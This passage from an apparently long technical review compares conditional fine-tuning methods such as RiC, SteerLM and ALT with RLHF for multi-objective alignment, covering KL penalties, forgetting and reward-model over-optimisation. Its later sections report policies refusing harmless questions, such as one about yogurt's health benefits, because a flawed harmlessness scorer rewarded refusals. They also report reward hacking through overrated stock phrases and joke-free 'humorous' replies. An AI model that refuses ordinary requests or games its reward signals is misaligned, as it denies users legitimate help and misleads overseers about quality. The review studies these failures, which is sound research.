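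One of their examples has three actions and three tasks. The first task requires action 1. The third succeeds 40% of the time with action 3 and 30% with action 1, so an ideal policy for it would always choose action 3. But suppose the pooled data contain equal numbers of the two actions, because the model often chose action 1 for the first task. A model trained to imitate the cases in which the third task succeeded then chooses action 3 only 57% of the time and succeeds 36% of the time. In their simulation, further rounds left the policies for two of the three tasks worse than at the start.

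The example depends on chance, since both actions sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. A fixed reward model, by contrast, gives a finished response the same score every time, so all examples with the same label have the same scores (apart from rounding), whichever request produced them. A perfectly trained model would therefore satisfy any request the data cover, however the data were pooled. This still holds when the model generates a response token by token, because it conditions on the same final scores at every token. So the proof that performance can fall doesn't carry over to idealised RiC.

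This problem can arise when labels vary between raters, though SteerLM's predicted labels avoid much of it. Pooling may also hurt an imperfect network, especially if most of the data come from a few kinds of request, as in RiC's online stage, where the targets all lie near the Pareto front. Eysenbach and colleagues tested a correction that also trains an unconditional model on the pool and uses the ratio of the two models' probabilities to reweight the earlier policy's actions. The median gain was 3% on standard goal-reaching tasks, but it rose to 149% when they skewed the distribution of actions and 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. RiC's front improved over its two online rounds, so there is no sign that pooling did serious harm there.

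### The gap between requested and obtained scores

The loss in conditional SFT doesn't depend on how the model's own outputs score, so a model can reach a low loss and still miss the scores users request.

When a user requests an extreme score, an imperfect model will tend to produce a response that scores closer to the average. Suppose a response's normalised helpfulness is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, its level of detail and its accuracy. Among training responses that score 2, each part contributes 1 on average. If the model has learned to control only detail, it reproduces the right level of detail but only average accuracy, which contributes 0. Its responses then score 1 on average when the user requests 2, and −1 when the user requests −2.

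In this example, requests and average results correlate perfectly, although every result is only half of what the user requested. The positive correlation that Yang and colleagues found for single rewards therefore shows that requesting a higher score tends to produce a higher one, but not that the results match the requests. This may be enough for choosing a trade-off, as long as the rule that converts weights into targets allows for the shortfall.

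Models respond less predictably to requested scores beyond those in the training data. Yang and colleagues suggest that their models may be able to extrapolate to higher rewards than the data contains. In offline RL, however, *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the performance of some return-conditioned models follows the requested return up to about the highest return in the dataset, then drops sharply. Whether this happens depends on data quality and the policy's architecture. Those results come from control tasks, so they don't establish that language models fail in the same way.

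With several rewards, a request can also combine familiar scores in an unfamiliar way. A model may have seen harmlessness scores of 3 and helpfulness scores of 3 many times, but never in the same prompt. A curve for a single reward can't show how the model handles that combination. The closest evidence is the order test by He and colleagues, in which RiC's results didn't always follow changes in the weights. That test measures the combined effect of RiC's conversion rule and the model's obedience to the scores.

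### SteerLM 2.0

The designers of SteerLM 2.0, which *HelpSteer2* introduced, tried to close this gap by scoring what the model writes in response to a request. The method starts from an ordinary SteerLM model and an ordinary SFT model. It then trains as follows:

1. **Turn scores into probabilities.** The reward model gives a response a number for each attribute, such as 3 out of 4 for helpfulness. The method places a bell-like Beta distribution around that number and reads off the probability of each possible rating.
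2. **Define the target.** By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with requested attributes $a$ is proportional to $P(a \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)$. The first factor comes from the reward model and the second from the SFT model.
3. **Sample.** For each of 20,000 prompts, the SteerLM model $Q'$ writes ten responses to the requested attributes.
4. **Weight the samples.** Each response gets the weight
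$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a,x)}.$$
The denominator corrects for the fact that the samples come from the SteerLM model and not from the target. The method then rescales the ten weights to sum to one, giving $w_i'$.
5. **Update the model.** For the model in training, $Q_\theta$, the method computes $Q_\theta(y_i \mid a,x)/Q'(y_i \mid a,x)$ and rescales these ratios to sum to one, giving $b_i'$. It then moves the parameters along $\sum_i (w_i' - b_i')\,\nabla_\theta\log Q_\theta(y_i \mid a,x)$.
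6. **Repeat.** The updated model writes new responses for a second round.

Suppose the reward model gives three samples probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of having the requested attributes, and the other factors in the weights are equal. At the start of training, $Q_\theta$ and $Q'$ are the same, so each $b_i'$ is one third. The coefficients are then about +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23, so the update makes the response that best fits the request more likely and the other two less likely. Ordinary conditional SFT would condition each response on its own scores and give it a coefficient of 1.

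Negative coefficients and fresh samples make SteerLM 2.0 resemble RLHF, but its target is still a distribution over responses that fit the request. If the requested verbosity is 2, a response loses probability for being either more or less verbose than that. The method also still has the coverage problem. Because the weights sum to one, each of the ten samples is weighted only relative to the others. If all ten miss the request badly, the least bad one still gets the largest weight.

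*HelpSteer2* reports training with only one combination of attribute scores, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The two rounds raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-part instructions, from 8.17 to 8.28. This small gain doesn't show whether the obtained attribute scores moved closer to the requested ones. Testing that would require requesting a range of combinations and scoring each attribute before and after the correction.

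### What conditional SFT has in its favour

Defenders of conditional SFT can reply that it learns from poor responses as well as good ones, so it may need fewer good examples than the coverage argument assumes. They can add that RL also depends on sampling good responses, because it can't reinforce a response that its starting model almost never produces.

Training on poor responses can help because the model learns which features of a text lower its score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare return-conditioned learning with imitation of only the best recorded episodes. Imitating only the top 1% discards the other 99%, while a conditional model trains on all of the data. However, the conditional model has to learn a more complicated function, which may require a larger network. One of their datasets that suits conditioning well contains only 25 human demonstrations of pen manipulation,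 which are good but not optimal. Decision Transformer outperformed both value-based RL methods on this dataset, but the value-based methods recovered with 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the SteerLM ablation, training on a small set of top-quality examples did slightly better than training on the whole dataset with human ratings in the prompt. The poorer responses therefore gave no visible benefit, perhaps because the ratings were inconsistent. But the ablation tested only requests for high quality, and poor responses may be more useful to a model that has to cover a range of scores.

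The reply about sampling is correct about the start of training. Sun notes that exploration is hard when a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of thousands, because most random departures from its usual text make the response worse. If the starting model reproduces its training data perfectly, a kind of response that makes up one in a thousand examples also makes up one in a thousand samples. Sampling one response to each of 30,000 prompts would then produce about 30 of that kind. A kind that makes up one in a million would probably not appear, so RLHF could not reinforce it directly.

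RLHF can reach excellent responses even if it samples none at the outset. It can reinforce a response that is slightly better than usual, then sample from the improved policy to find a better one. This works if the reward rises gradually between ordinary and excellent responses, but fails if every intermediate step lowers the reward. Conditional SFT can do the same by repeating its online stage, which requires generating and scoring more responses. A fair test of the coverage argument would give both methods the same number of new responses, collected in the same number of rounds, and check whether RLHF's lead is largest where the original data are sparsest.

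## The starting model, forgetting and the KL penalty

In the 2024 comparison, RiC started from the base version of Llama-2 7B, while scalarised RLHF and Rewarded Soups started from a copy already fine-tuned on preferred responses. Yang and colleagues suspect that this extra SFT stage explains RiC's clear lead in summarisation.

### The forgetting hypothesis

The base model's summaries scored high on faithfulness but low on both measures of summary quality. SFT on preferred summaries raised the quality scores and lowered faithfulness. PPO then started from this less faithful model, with a KL penalty for moving away from it, and faithfulness was hard to raise again. Yang and colleagues propose that RiC could use its target scores to restore what the base model did well while also improving the other rewards.

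Yang and colleagues measured the scores of the base model, the SFT model and the final policies, but they present the causal explanation as a hypothesis. They didn't vary the starting model to test it.

"Forgetting" may also be the wrong word for the drop in faithfulness. It usually means losing an ability that later training doesn't exercise, but here SFT trained the model on summarisation itself. The model may have learned to write summaries that people preferred but that score lower on faithfulness. A base model can also score high on faithfulness by copying sentences from the post. On either explanation, the SFT model could still write faithful summaries but would do so less often. RLHF can make a rare kind of response common again, so such a drop should be easier to reverse than a lost ability.

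RiC also had as much supervised training as the RLHF baselines. Its offline stage and the baselines' SFT stage both ran for 20,000 steps of eight examples, with the same initial learning rate and adapter settings. That is nearly eleven passes over the 14,900 posts if each supplies one summary. So if RiC stayed faithful, the amount of fine-tuning can't explain why the SFT model was less faithful. The more likely causes are that the SFT stage used only preferred responses and no scores, while RiC learned from good and bad responses, each labelled with its scores. RiC may therefore have learned to be faithful from the labelled summaries, rather than retained it from the base model.

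### Could RLHF have recovered the lost faithfulness?

The KL penalty would have allowed a recovery unless faithful summaries had become very rare. If they made up 5% of the SFT model's output, a policy that wrote only faithful summaries could have a KL divergence from that model of about 3 nats, which is the target KL that Yang and colleagues list. Starting from the same 5%, if faithful summaries scored one point higher than the rest, the optimal policy under their penalty coefficient of 0.2 would write them 89% of the time.

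Another possible explanation is that nothing was permanently lost, but PPO had too little training to undo what SFT had done. PPO made one pass over the posts, at a learning rate 14 times lower than the initial rate of the SFT stage.

The 2026 summarisation results count against a strong version of the hypothesis. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Rewarded Soups had a much lower hypervolume than RiC, as in 2024, but Bone Soups and MAESTRO both had higher hypervolumes than RiC. All three RLHF methods used the same PPO settings, and a damaged starting model should have held them all back. The way Rewarded Soups combines its experts better explains its low score there. Hypervolume doesn't measure faithfulness separately, though, so all three methods could still have lost some faithfulness.

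### Does RL forget less than SFT?

Recent experiments have mostly found that RL damages a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained language and robotics models on new tasks with both methods. At similar performance on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task.

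They argue that RL favours solutions close to the original model. Suppose a base model gives the right answer to a question as a fraction 30% of the time and as a decimal 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. The closest policy that is always right would use fractions 97% of the time and decimals 3%, with a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats from the base model. RL tends towards such a policy because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. SFT follows its dataset, so if every example uses decimals, the fine-tuned model ends up equally accurate but 4.6 nats from the base model.

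It is less clear how closely forgetting follows KL. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so KL explained only about 27% of the variation. Its KL estimates used just 100 examples, and noise may have weakened the correlation. The paper still confirmed the main finding, as its models trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO, had smaller KL divergences and lost less performance on other tasks than its SFT models.

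*Retaining by Doing* also found that SFT caused less forgetting when it used responses produced by RL. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on the source of the responses as well as the training signal. By the same reasoning, RiC's online stage, which trains on the model's own responses, should cause less forgetting than its offline stage.

#### SFT followed by PPO

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, studied the same training sequence as the 2024 RLHF baselines. They fine-tuned two models to play a card game in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four card values. Under the standard rules, jacks, queens and kings count as 10. To test generalisation, the researchers changed these values to 11, 12 and 13.

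| Accuracy under the changed rules | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Accuracy under the standard rules kept rising throughout SFT, so the usual test would not have revealed the damage. PPO then recovered three quarters of Llama's loss and nearly all of Qwen's, but somewhat reduced accuracy under the standard rules. The paper reports a recovery of up to 85% for Llama, which doesn't match its accuracy figures. When SFT had gone on too long, PPO could no longer restore the lost performance.

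The evidence from Qwen is weak. Jin and colleagues chose the best SFT checkpoint by its accuracy under the changed rules, which tends to exaggerate the later drop. The percentages would also fit a test of 234 hands, in which case Qwen's accuracy fell and recovered by only six hands.

These results partly support Yang and colleagues' hypothesis. Long SFT can leave damage that PPO doesn't repair, and eleven passes over a small dataset is long. But in the card game PPO usually repaired most of the damage, even though the test used different rules. Faithfulness should be easier to recover, because it was one of PPO's rewards.

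#### How both findings can be true

The claim that RL forgets less than SFT is about changes during the RL stage, but faithfulness dropped earlier, during SFT. Suppose a base model writes faithful summaries 60% of the time and SFT reduces this to 10%. An RL stage that changes the SFT model very little will keep the rate near 10% rather than return it to 60%. RL's tendency to stay close to its starting model therefore makes the hypothesis more plausible, since it would also help preserve the loss of faithfulness.

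The same findings raise a problem for the rest of the hypothesis, because RiC is a form of SFT and should forget more than RL would from the same starting model. If RiC did retain the base model's faithfulness, the scores in its prompts must have prevented this forgetting, perhaps by keeping the faithful style separate from the preferred one. One could test this by measuring how far RiC moves from the base model when prompted for maximum faithfulness, but Yang and colleagues don't report that distance.

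### How the KL budget limits a front

A simple model shows how strongly KL limits the rewards. Suppose the weighted reward of the reference model's responses has a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. RLHF's ideal policy then raises the average weighted reward by $s^2/\beta$, at a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$\text{gain} = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

If two rewards each have a standard deviation of one and their correlation is −0.65, then at equal weights a policy 3 nats from the reference model gains 1.02 on each reward, and a policy 6 nats away gains 1.45. The whole front moves outward in the same proportion, and the hypervolume measured from the reference model's average rewards doubles. On a plot of average rewards, this would look like a better method, although the only difference is the greater distance from the reference model. That distance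 may also cause harm that the plot doesn't show, such as the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues measured.

The coefficient $\beta$ alone doesn't determine how far the policy moves from the starting model. Lee and colleagues use an adaptive controller, which raises the coefficient when the policy's KL divergence exceeds a target and lowers it when the divergence falls short. Like Yang and colleagues, they list a coefficient of 0.2 and a target of 3. In the normal model with $s = 1$, a fixed coefficient of 0.2 would allow a divergence of 12.5 nats, so the controller would have to raise the coefficient to about 0.41 to meet the target. With a narrower spread of rewards, the same settings would produce a different final coefficient.

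Neither group reports the KL divergence of the policies on its Pareto fronts, and RiC's loss contains no penalty for moving away from the base model. Some of the gap between RiC and the RLHF methods could therefore come from a difference in how far their policies moved from that model. The published results don't show which method this difference would favour.

### Should a shared policy have a weaker penalty?

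The same $\beta$ may restrain one policy that serves every weight vector more than it restrains an expert trained on a single reward. Lee and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a shared policy that ignores the weights in its prompt. Its training objective then depends only on the average weights, $\boldsymbol{\mu} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}]$, and the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\boldsymbol{\mu}\cdot\mathbf{r}/\beta}$. For an expert trained on reward $m$ with coefficient $\beta_b$, it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_m/\beta_b}$. Reward $m$ has the same influence in both exponents only if

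$$\beta = \beta_b\,\mu_m.$$

If training treats all $N$ objectives alike, each objective has an average weight of $1/N$, so the shared policy needs a KL coefficient of $\beta_b/N$. An expert's coefficient of 0.2 would become 0.1 for two objectives and 0.067 for three.

Lee and colleagues tried these two values and report gains for MAESTRO, but they also multiplied the target KL by the number of objectives, and they acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the larger budget. In the normal model above, doubling the KL divergence increases every gain by 41% without any change in method. This doesn't undermine MAESTRO's lead in the main results, where its listed coefficient is 0.2, the same as for the other PPO methods.

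The formula is exact only for a policy that ignores its weights. It doesn't account for a policy that follows them and so can respond more strongly to an objective when that objective's weight is high. The right correction also depends on which policy is being matched. To match a policy trained at weights $\mathbf{w}$, the coefficient for reward $m$ would have to be $\beta_b\,\mu_m/w_m$. With $\beta_b = 0.2$ and average weights of one half, matching a policy trained at (0.8, 0.2) would require a coefficient of 0.125 for the first reward and 0.5 for the second, so no single coefficient would work. Matching a policy trained at equal weights would require no correction. MAESTRO's adversary also changes the average weights during training. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the scaling as a compromise that corrects for incomplete conditioning.

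Matching the exponents doesn't match the KL divergences either. In the normal model, a shared policy with half the expert's coefficient has 0.7 times the expert's KL divergence if the two rewards have a correlation of −0.65, but twice as much if they are uncorrelated.

Lee and colleagues also divide a weight-conditioned policy's shortfall from the best attainable reward into two parts, one caused by the KL penalty and the other by sharing one imperfectly trained network. The first part is the same for methods with the same $\beta$, reference model and rewards, so comparing them can show how much of the shortfall comes from sharing. A comparison with RiC can't separate the two parts in this way, because RiC has no KL penalty.

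### Reward and perplexity together

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* reports a rough measure of distance alongside reward. Its method, ALT, has the model write responses, labels them in words, trains the model to produce each response given its label, and repeats the process. In the summarisation experiment, a reward model ranked the responses, and their ranking determined their labels, which ran from "Excellent" to "Horrible". Training started from an SFT model with six billion parameters.

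The measure of distance is perplexity under that SFT model, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Low perplexity means that the SFT model assigns the text high probability.

| | Reward | Perplexity | Average length | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.89 | 1.96 | 31 | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | 2.29 | 68 | 116,000 |
| Quark | 3.52 | 1.82 | 49 | 19,000 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 2.20 | 46 | 19,000 |
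| Human-written summaries | 2.89 | 11.84 | 33 | – |

Quark and ALT both learn by imitating labelled responses, and both scored higher than PPO with lower perplexity. Conditional SFT on a model's own samples therefore doesn't have to drift further from the starting model than RLHF to reach a given reward, at least with one objective. The ALT and Quark runs didn't need a KL penalty, but they did need a lot of sampling. Each of ten rounds drew 96 responses for each of 2,048 prompts, nearly two million responses in total.

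Perplexity is an imperfect substitute for KL divergence, though. A policy that always gave the SFT model's most likely answer would have low perplexity but none of that model's variety. Quark's perplexity is lower than the SFT model's own, although no model can be closer to the SFT model than the SFT model itself. High perplexity isn't necessarily bad either, since the human-written summaries have by far the highest. Reward isn't decisive either. Quark's summaries had a higher average reward than PPO's, but GPT-4 preferred them only 36% of the time, while ALT and PPO were level.

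#### The SteerLM variant

The same study compared ALT with a variant of SteerLM on dialogue, starting from an SFT model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 sorted responses into four categories. ALT's prompts gave the category in words, such as "Harmless and very helpful", while the SteerLM variant turned it into numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2".

Over 20 rounds, ALT stayed close to the SFT model, while the SteerLM variant moved far from it and reached a very large perplexity. The SteerLM variant became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, either refusing or giving irrelevant answers. When a user asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, the variant replied repeatedly that the sister was not a living person.

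This is weak evidence against SteerLM itself, because the variant differed from the original in several ways:

- GPT-3.5 supplied the labels, not a trained attribute prediction model.
- It used two attributes, not seven.
- It trained repeatedly on its own responses, in rounds that each used far fewer examples than the original's single large run on existing data.

The method that drifted closely matches ALT. Both used the same labeller and neither had a KL penalty, so the main known difference is the form of the label. The starting model had already learned what "very helpful" means, but it had to learn the numerical code. If it learned the code poorly, repeated training on its own responses could have amplified the errors. The study doesn't test this explanation.

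#### A KL penalty for conditional SFT

In a separate experiment on reducing toxicity, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* did include a KL penalty. With $f$ for the label and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the loss was

$$-\log\pi(y\mid x,f) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,f)\big),$$

plus a term that rewarded varied output. The penalty was important here for preventing gibberish with a low toxicity score. The researchers suggest that it mattered more because training began from a plain pretrained model and the task was only to continue a few words of text. RiC also starts from a pretrained model, so a similar penalty might be useful there, and it would give conditional SFT a direct control over distance.

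### An experiment to isolate the starting model

The 2024 summarisation experiment tested only two of the four combinations of starting model and training signal.

| Starting model | Conditional SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | RiC | Not tested |
| After SFT on preferred summaries | Not tested | Scalarised RLHF, Rewarded Soups |

Running RiC from the SFT model and RLHF from the base model would separate the effect of the SFT stage from that of the training signal. If the SFT stage was responsible for RiC's lead, RiC should lose much of that lead when it starts from the SFT model, and RLHF should reach higher faithfulness when it starts from the base model. If RiC keeps its lead from both starting points, the training signal is the more likely cause.

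PPO may learn slowly from a base model that rarely writes a usable summary. Both methods could instead start from the same SFT checkpoints, taken after, say, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that any damage should grow with the number of steps. Adding a starting model trained on all of RiC's summaries, but without their scores, would show whether selecting preferred summaries causes the loss of faithfulness.

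Each method would also need to be trained at several penalty strengths, using $\beta$ for RLHF and a penalty like ALT's for conditional SFT. Researchers could then compare fronts at equal KL divergence from the base model, estimated on the same prompts for every policy. Measuring each policy from its own starting point would leave out the divergence added by RLHF's SFT stage, where the suspected damage occurred.

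## How far each method depends on its reward models

Conditional SFT and RLHF both learn what counts as a good response from reward models, which make mistakes. In the one direct test, these mistakes hurt conditional SFT more than RLHF. The opposite is usually expected, because RLHF trains a policy to get the highest score and so should lead it to responses that the reward model overrates, whereas conditional SFT imitates existing responses, most of which nobody wrote to score well.

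### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the score from a reward model while the quality that the score stands for gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of paid human raters. They called this model's scores the gold reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked the gold reward.

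The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Under the first formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. Under the second, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times, so RL used more KL both to improve and to deteriorate. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, and RL reached the higher peak. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

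The best-of-$n$ result weakens the usual expectation, because this method returns only ordinary samples from the starting model and its gold reward still fell. When a user requests a very rare, very high score, an ideal conditional model does roughly what best-of-$n$ does when it picks the best of many samples. Staying close to real responses therefore gives little protection if the selection among them is severe enough.

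More recent work relates the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, $K$ the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(2pM)$, the data can't support any further gain in true reward, and more optimisation only risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises this ceiling slowly. Increasing $2pM$ from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the maximum gain from $3.7\sigma$ to $4.3\sigma$.

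Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-logarithmic form with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The experiments used one reward at a time, with best-of-$n$ sampling or direct reweighting of responses, so they don't test PPO or a trade-off front.

#### Why conflicting rewards make it worse

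A simple case from Gao and colleagues extends easily to several rewards. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true reward is normal too, the real share of any gain in the score is

$$\frac{\text{variance of the true reward}}{\text{variance of the true reward} + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

The same formula applies to a weighted sum of two rewards. In this example, the true rewards each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.65, while each scorer has an independent error with a variance of 0.25.

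| Weights | Variance of true weighted reward | Variance of error | Real share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.307 | 0.145 | 68% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.175 | 0.125 | 58% |

Because the two rewards conflict, they partly cancel when summed, but their independent errors don't. A plotted front therefore exaggerates the improvement most in the middle, where users look for a compromise. If the rewards were uncorrelated, 80% of the plotted improvement would be real at every weighting.

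This kind of error gives no reason to prefer either method. An ideal conditional model asked for equally high scores on both objectives would also achieve only 58% of those scores. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise the figure to 85% for both methods, but errors the scorers share would remain.

Noise of this kind can't fully explain over-optimisation, because it shrinks the true gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so some of the proxies' errors must have been larger or more systematic.

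### Wrong descriptions and wrong incentives

In conditional SFT, a scoring error mislabels a training response. If the reward model overrates a poor answer, the language model learns to write poor answers when the prompt specifies a high score. In RLHF, the same error rewards the policy for the overrated answer, so the policy produces more answers like it.

Random rating errors do more harm in conditional fine-tuning, which uses the ratings as descriptions of the responses, than in RLHF. Suppose a fifth of the responses to a prompt are good, and raters mark each response as good or bad but get one in ten wrong. Out of 100 responses, 18 good ones and 8 bad ones are labeled good. A conditional model that fits this data perfectly gives a good response only 69% of the time when asked for one, and more data of the same quality won't help.

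RLHF with fresh ratings from the same people would average out their mistakes. A good response gets an average reward of 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, so the rating errors only reduce the difference from 1 to 0.8. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the optimal policy gives a good response 93% of the time, compared with 97% without rating errors.

This advantage mostly disappears when both methods use the same trained reward model. The reward model has already averaged over many raters and gives a finished response the same score every time, so its remaining errors repeat. Suppose that 20% of responses are careful and deserve a score of 1, 79% are weak and deserve 0, and 1% also deserve 0 but get 3 because they contain a stock phrase that the reward model overrates.

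| Policy | Careful | Weak | Stock phrase | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| RLHF, KL coefficient 1 | 35% | 51% | 13% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| RLHF, KL coefficient 0.5 | 23% | 13% | 64% | 2.15 | 0.23 |
| RLHF, KL coefficient 0.2 | 0.1% | < 0.1% | 99.9% | 3.00 | 0.001 |
| Conditional SFT, asked for 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
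| Conditional SFT, asked for 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the true value of RLHF's responses rises and then falls, the same pattern Gao and colleagues measured. Conditional SFT avoids the error completely if the user requests a score of 1, but makes it in every response if the user requests a 3. RiC's usual rule requests the top of the range for at least one objective, where overrated responses are concentrated.

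RiC's online stage can reinforce such errors. If a response passes the filter only because a reward model scored it too high, it goes back into training with the inflated score as its label.

### Re-scoring the same responses

Lee and colleagues tested how much each method's front depends on the reward models used in training. They rescored the methods' existing responses from the harmlessness-helpfulness trade-off with held-out reward models, one per objective. If a method had merely learned the quirks of its training reward models, its front should shrink.

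MAESTRO, the weight-conditioned RL policy, still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. RiC's front fell well inside those of the RL-based methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RiC's training, which teaches the model to reproduce the scores of particular reward models and so makes RiC more dependent on them than the other methods are.

That explanation is incomplete, because PPO gets its reward from the same scorers and pushes the model directly toward outputs they score too highly. If fitting a scorer were enough to cause a collapse, MAESTRO should have collapsed too.

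It is also unclear how much of RiC's fall appears only on the held-out scorers. On BeaverTails, RiC already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on the training scorers, so its front would probably have trailed on any reasonable scorer. A fall on HH-RLHF would be more surprising, since RiC had beaten Rewarded Soups there in two earlier experiments. But Lee and colleagues advise caution in reading the held-out scores on that dataset, for reasons given below.

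They published the re-scored fronts as a plot, without hypervolumes. Comparing the old gap with the new one would require each method's gain over the SFT model on both sets of scorers, with every scorer rescaled to the same spread on the SFT model's responses. Some loss is normal for any method, as the noise calculation shows, but these figures would show whether RiC loses a larger share of its gain than MAESTRO does.

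If it does, RiC's extreme requests are a more specific explanation than fitting the scorers. Such requests force the model to extrapolate, which it may do by exaggerating surface features that the training scorer rewards and another scorer doesn't. Requesting moderate scores would then reduce the loss. A second check would swap the scorers, training on the held-out pair and testing on the original pair. If RiC's front fell just as far, its dependence on its scorers would be general rather than specific to the original pair.

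The PPO policies may have done well because they never moved far enough from their starting model to over-optimise. Their listed target was a KL divergence of 3 nats. Taken literally, the bound of Aouad and colleagues implies that about twenty relevant compared responses per prompt are enough for data to stop being the limit at that distance. The bound is too stylised to settle the matter, and the actual divergences are unpublished, but 3 nats is a modest target, so the test doesn't show that RLHF would still do well under a much weaker penalty.

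Held-out scorers can share the training scorers' biases. If both overrate long answers, for example, a policy that learned to write long answers will still score higher. The test is therefore good evidence that MAESTRO doesn't depend on quirks unique to its training scorers, but weaker evidence that people would prefer its responses.

### Refusing to discuss yogurt

The held-out scorers exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward on HH-RLHF. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused harmless questions, such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training scorer gave these refusals a positive score, and the held-out scorer gave them a negative one. Lee and colleagues conclude that this is why the harmlessness-heavy half of every HH-RLHF front got worse on both axes.

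The scorer's training data may explain the fault. Crowdworkers were trying to provoke bad behaviour in those conversations, so the data would have included few cases in which refusing was pointless.

Lee and colleagues say that the fault affects every method equally. All the methods did train on the same scorer, but those that raise its score most will tend to refuse most often, so the fault could favour the strongest optimiser on the original plots. The fault also matters for the 2024 results, because Yang and colleagues used the same scorer and dataset. It may explain why their model gave vague replies at full harmlessness, claiming not to understand a request.

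Lee and colleagues consider refusal the correct response to BeaverTails prompts because the prompts are genuinely harmful, and they treat that dataset as the clean comparison. This is mostly reasonable, but one BeaverTails prompt asks about animals to hunt for fun, and MAESTRO refuses it at full harmlessness although hunting is legal in many places. A scorer that favours refusals would miss such cases on BeaverTails too.

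### Humour without jokes

The humour reward has a similar weakness. Its classifier gives higher scores to brief, casual replies, and Lee and colleagues describe humour the same way in their prompt for MAESTRO, telling the model to be brief and casual and to "ask quick clarifying questions or add light, playful asides". But a user who asks for humour probably wants something funny. Since the front for humour against helpfulness narrowed without such descriptions, part of its width may come from telling the model what the classifier rewards.

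Luo and colleagues trained scalarised RLHF, RiC and multi-objective decoding on Qwen3-8B. They say all three are more prone than training-free methods to exploit weaknesses in reward models without writing anything meaningful. They give sample answers to a request for a story about nuclear physics. With a weight of 0.7 on humour, the RLHF answer repeats that the model isn't an expert and isn't sure it should answer. The RiC answer consists of two sentences about the Big Bang and a remark about whether that was the kind of story the user wanted. Neither answer contains a joke, but both are short and informal, which the classifier rewards.

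These samples suggest that the problem isn't specific to reinforcement learning, but they are weak evidence. They come from one prompt, in a paper that promotes a competing method, and Luo and colleagues don't report how often such answers occur. Their front also gives some reason to doubt that the trained methods exploited the reward models. Successful exploitation should have raised their scores, but they generally scored lower than the training-free methods on the same two reward models. The trained models may have learned a style that scores well on the humour classifier but loses too much helpfulness, or they may write worse after training.

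### Who should judge a front?

Adding more reward models won't resolve these doubts if they share the same faults. GPT-4 mostly preferred PPO's summaries to Quark's, even though Quark's had a higher average reward. A method that leads on a plot of reward-model scores could likewise do worse under a different judge. The dialogue fronts of Yang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues are all based on such scores.

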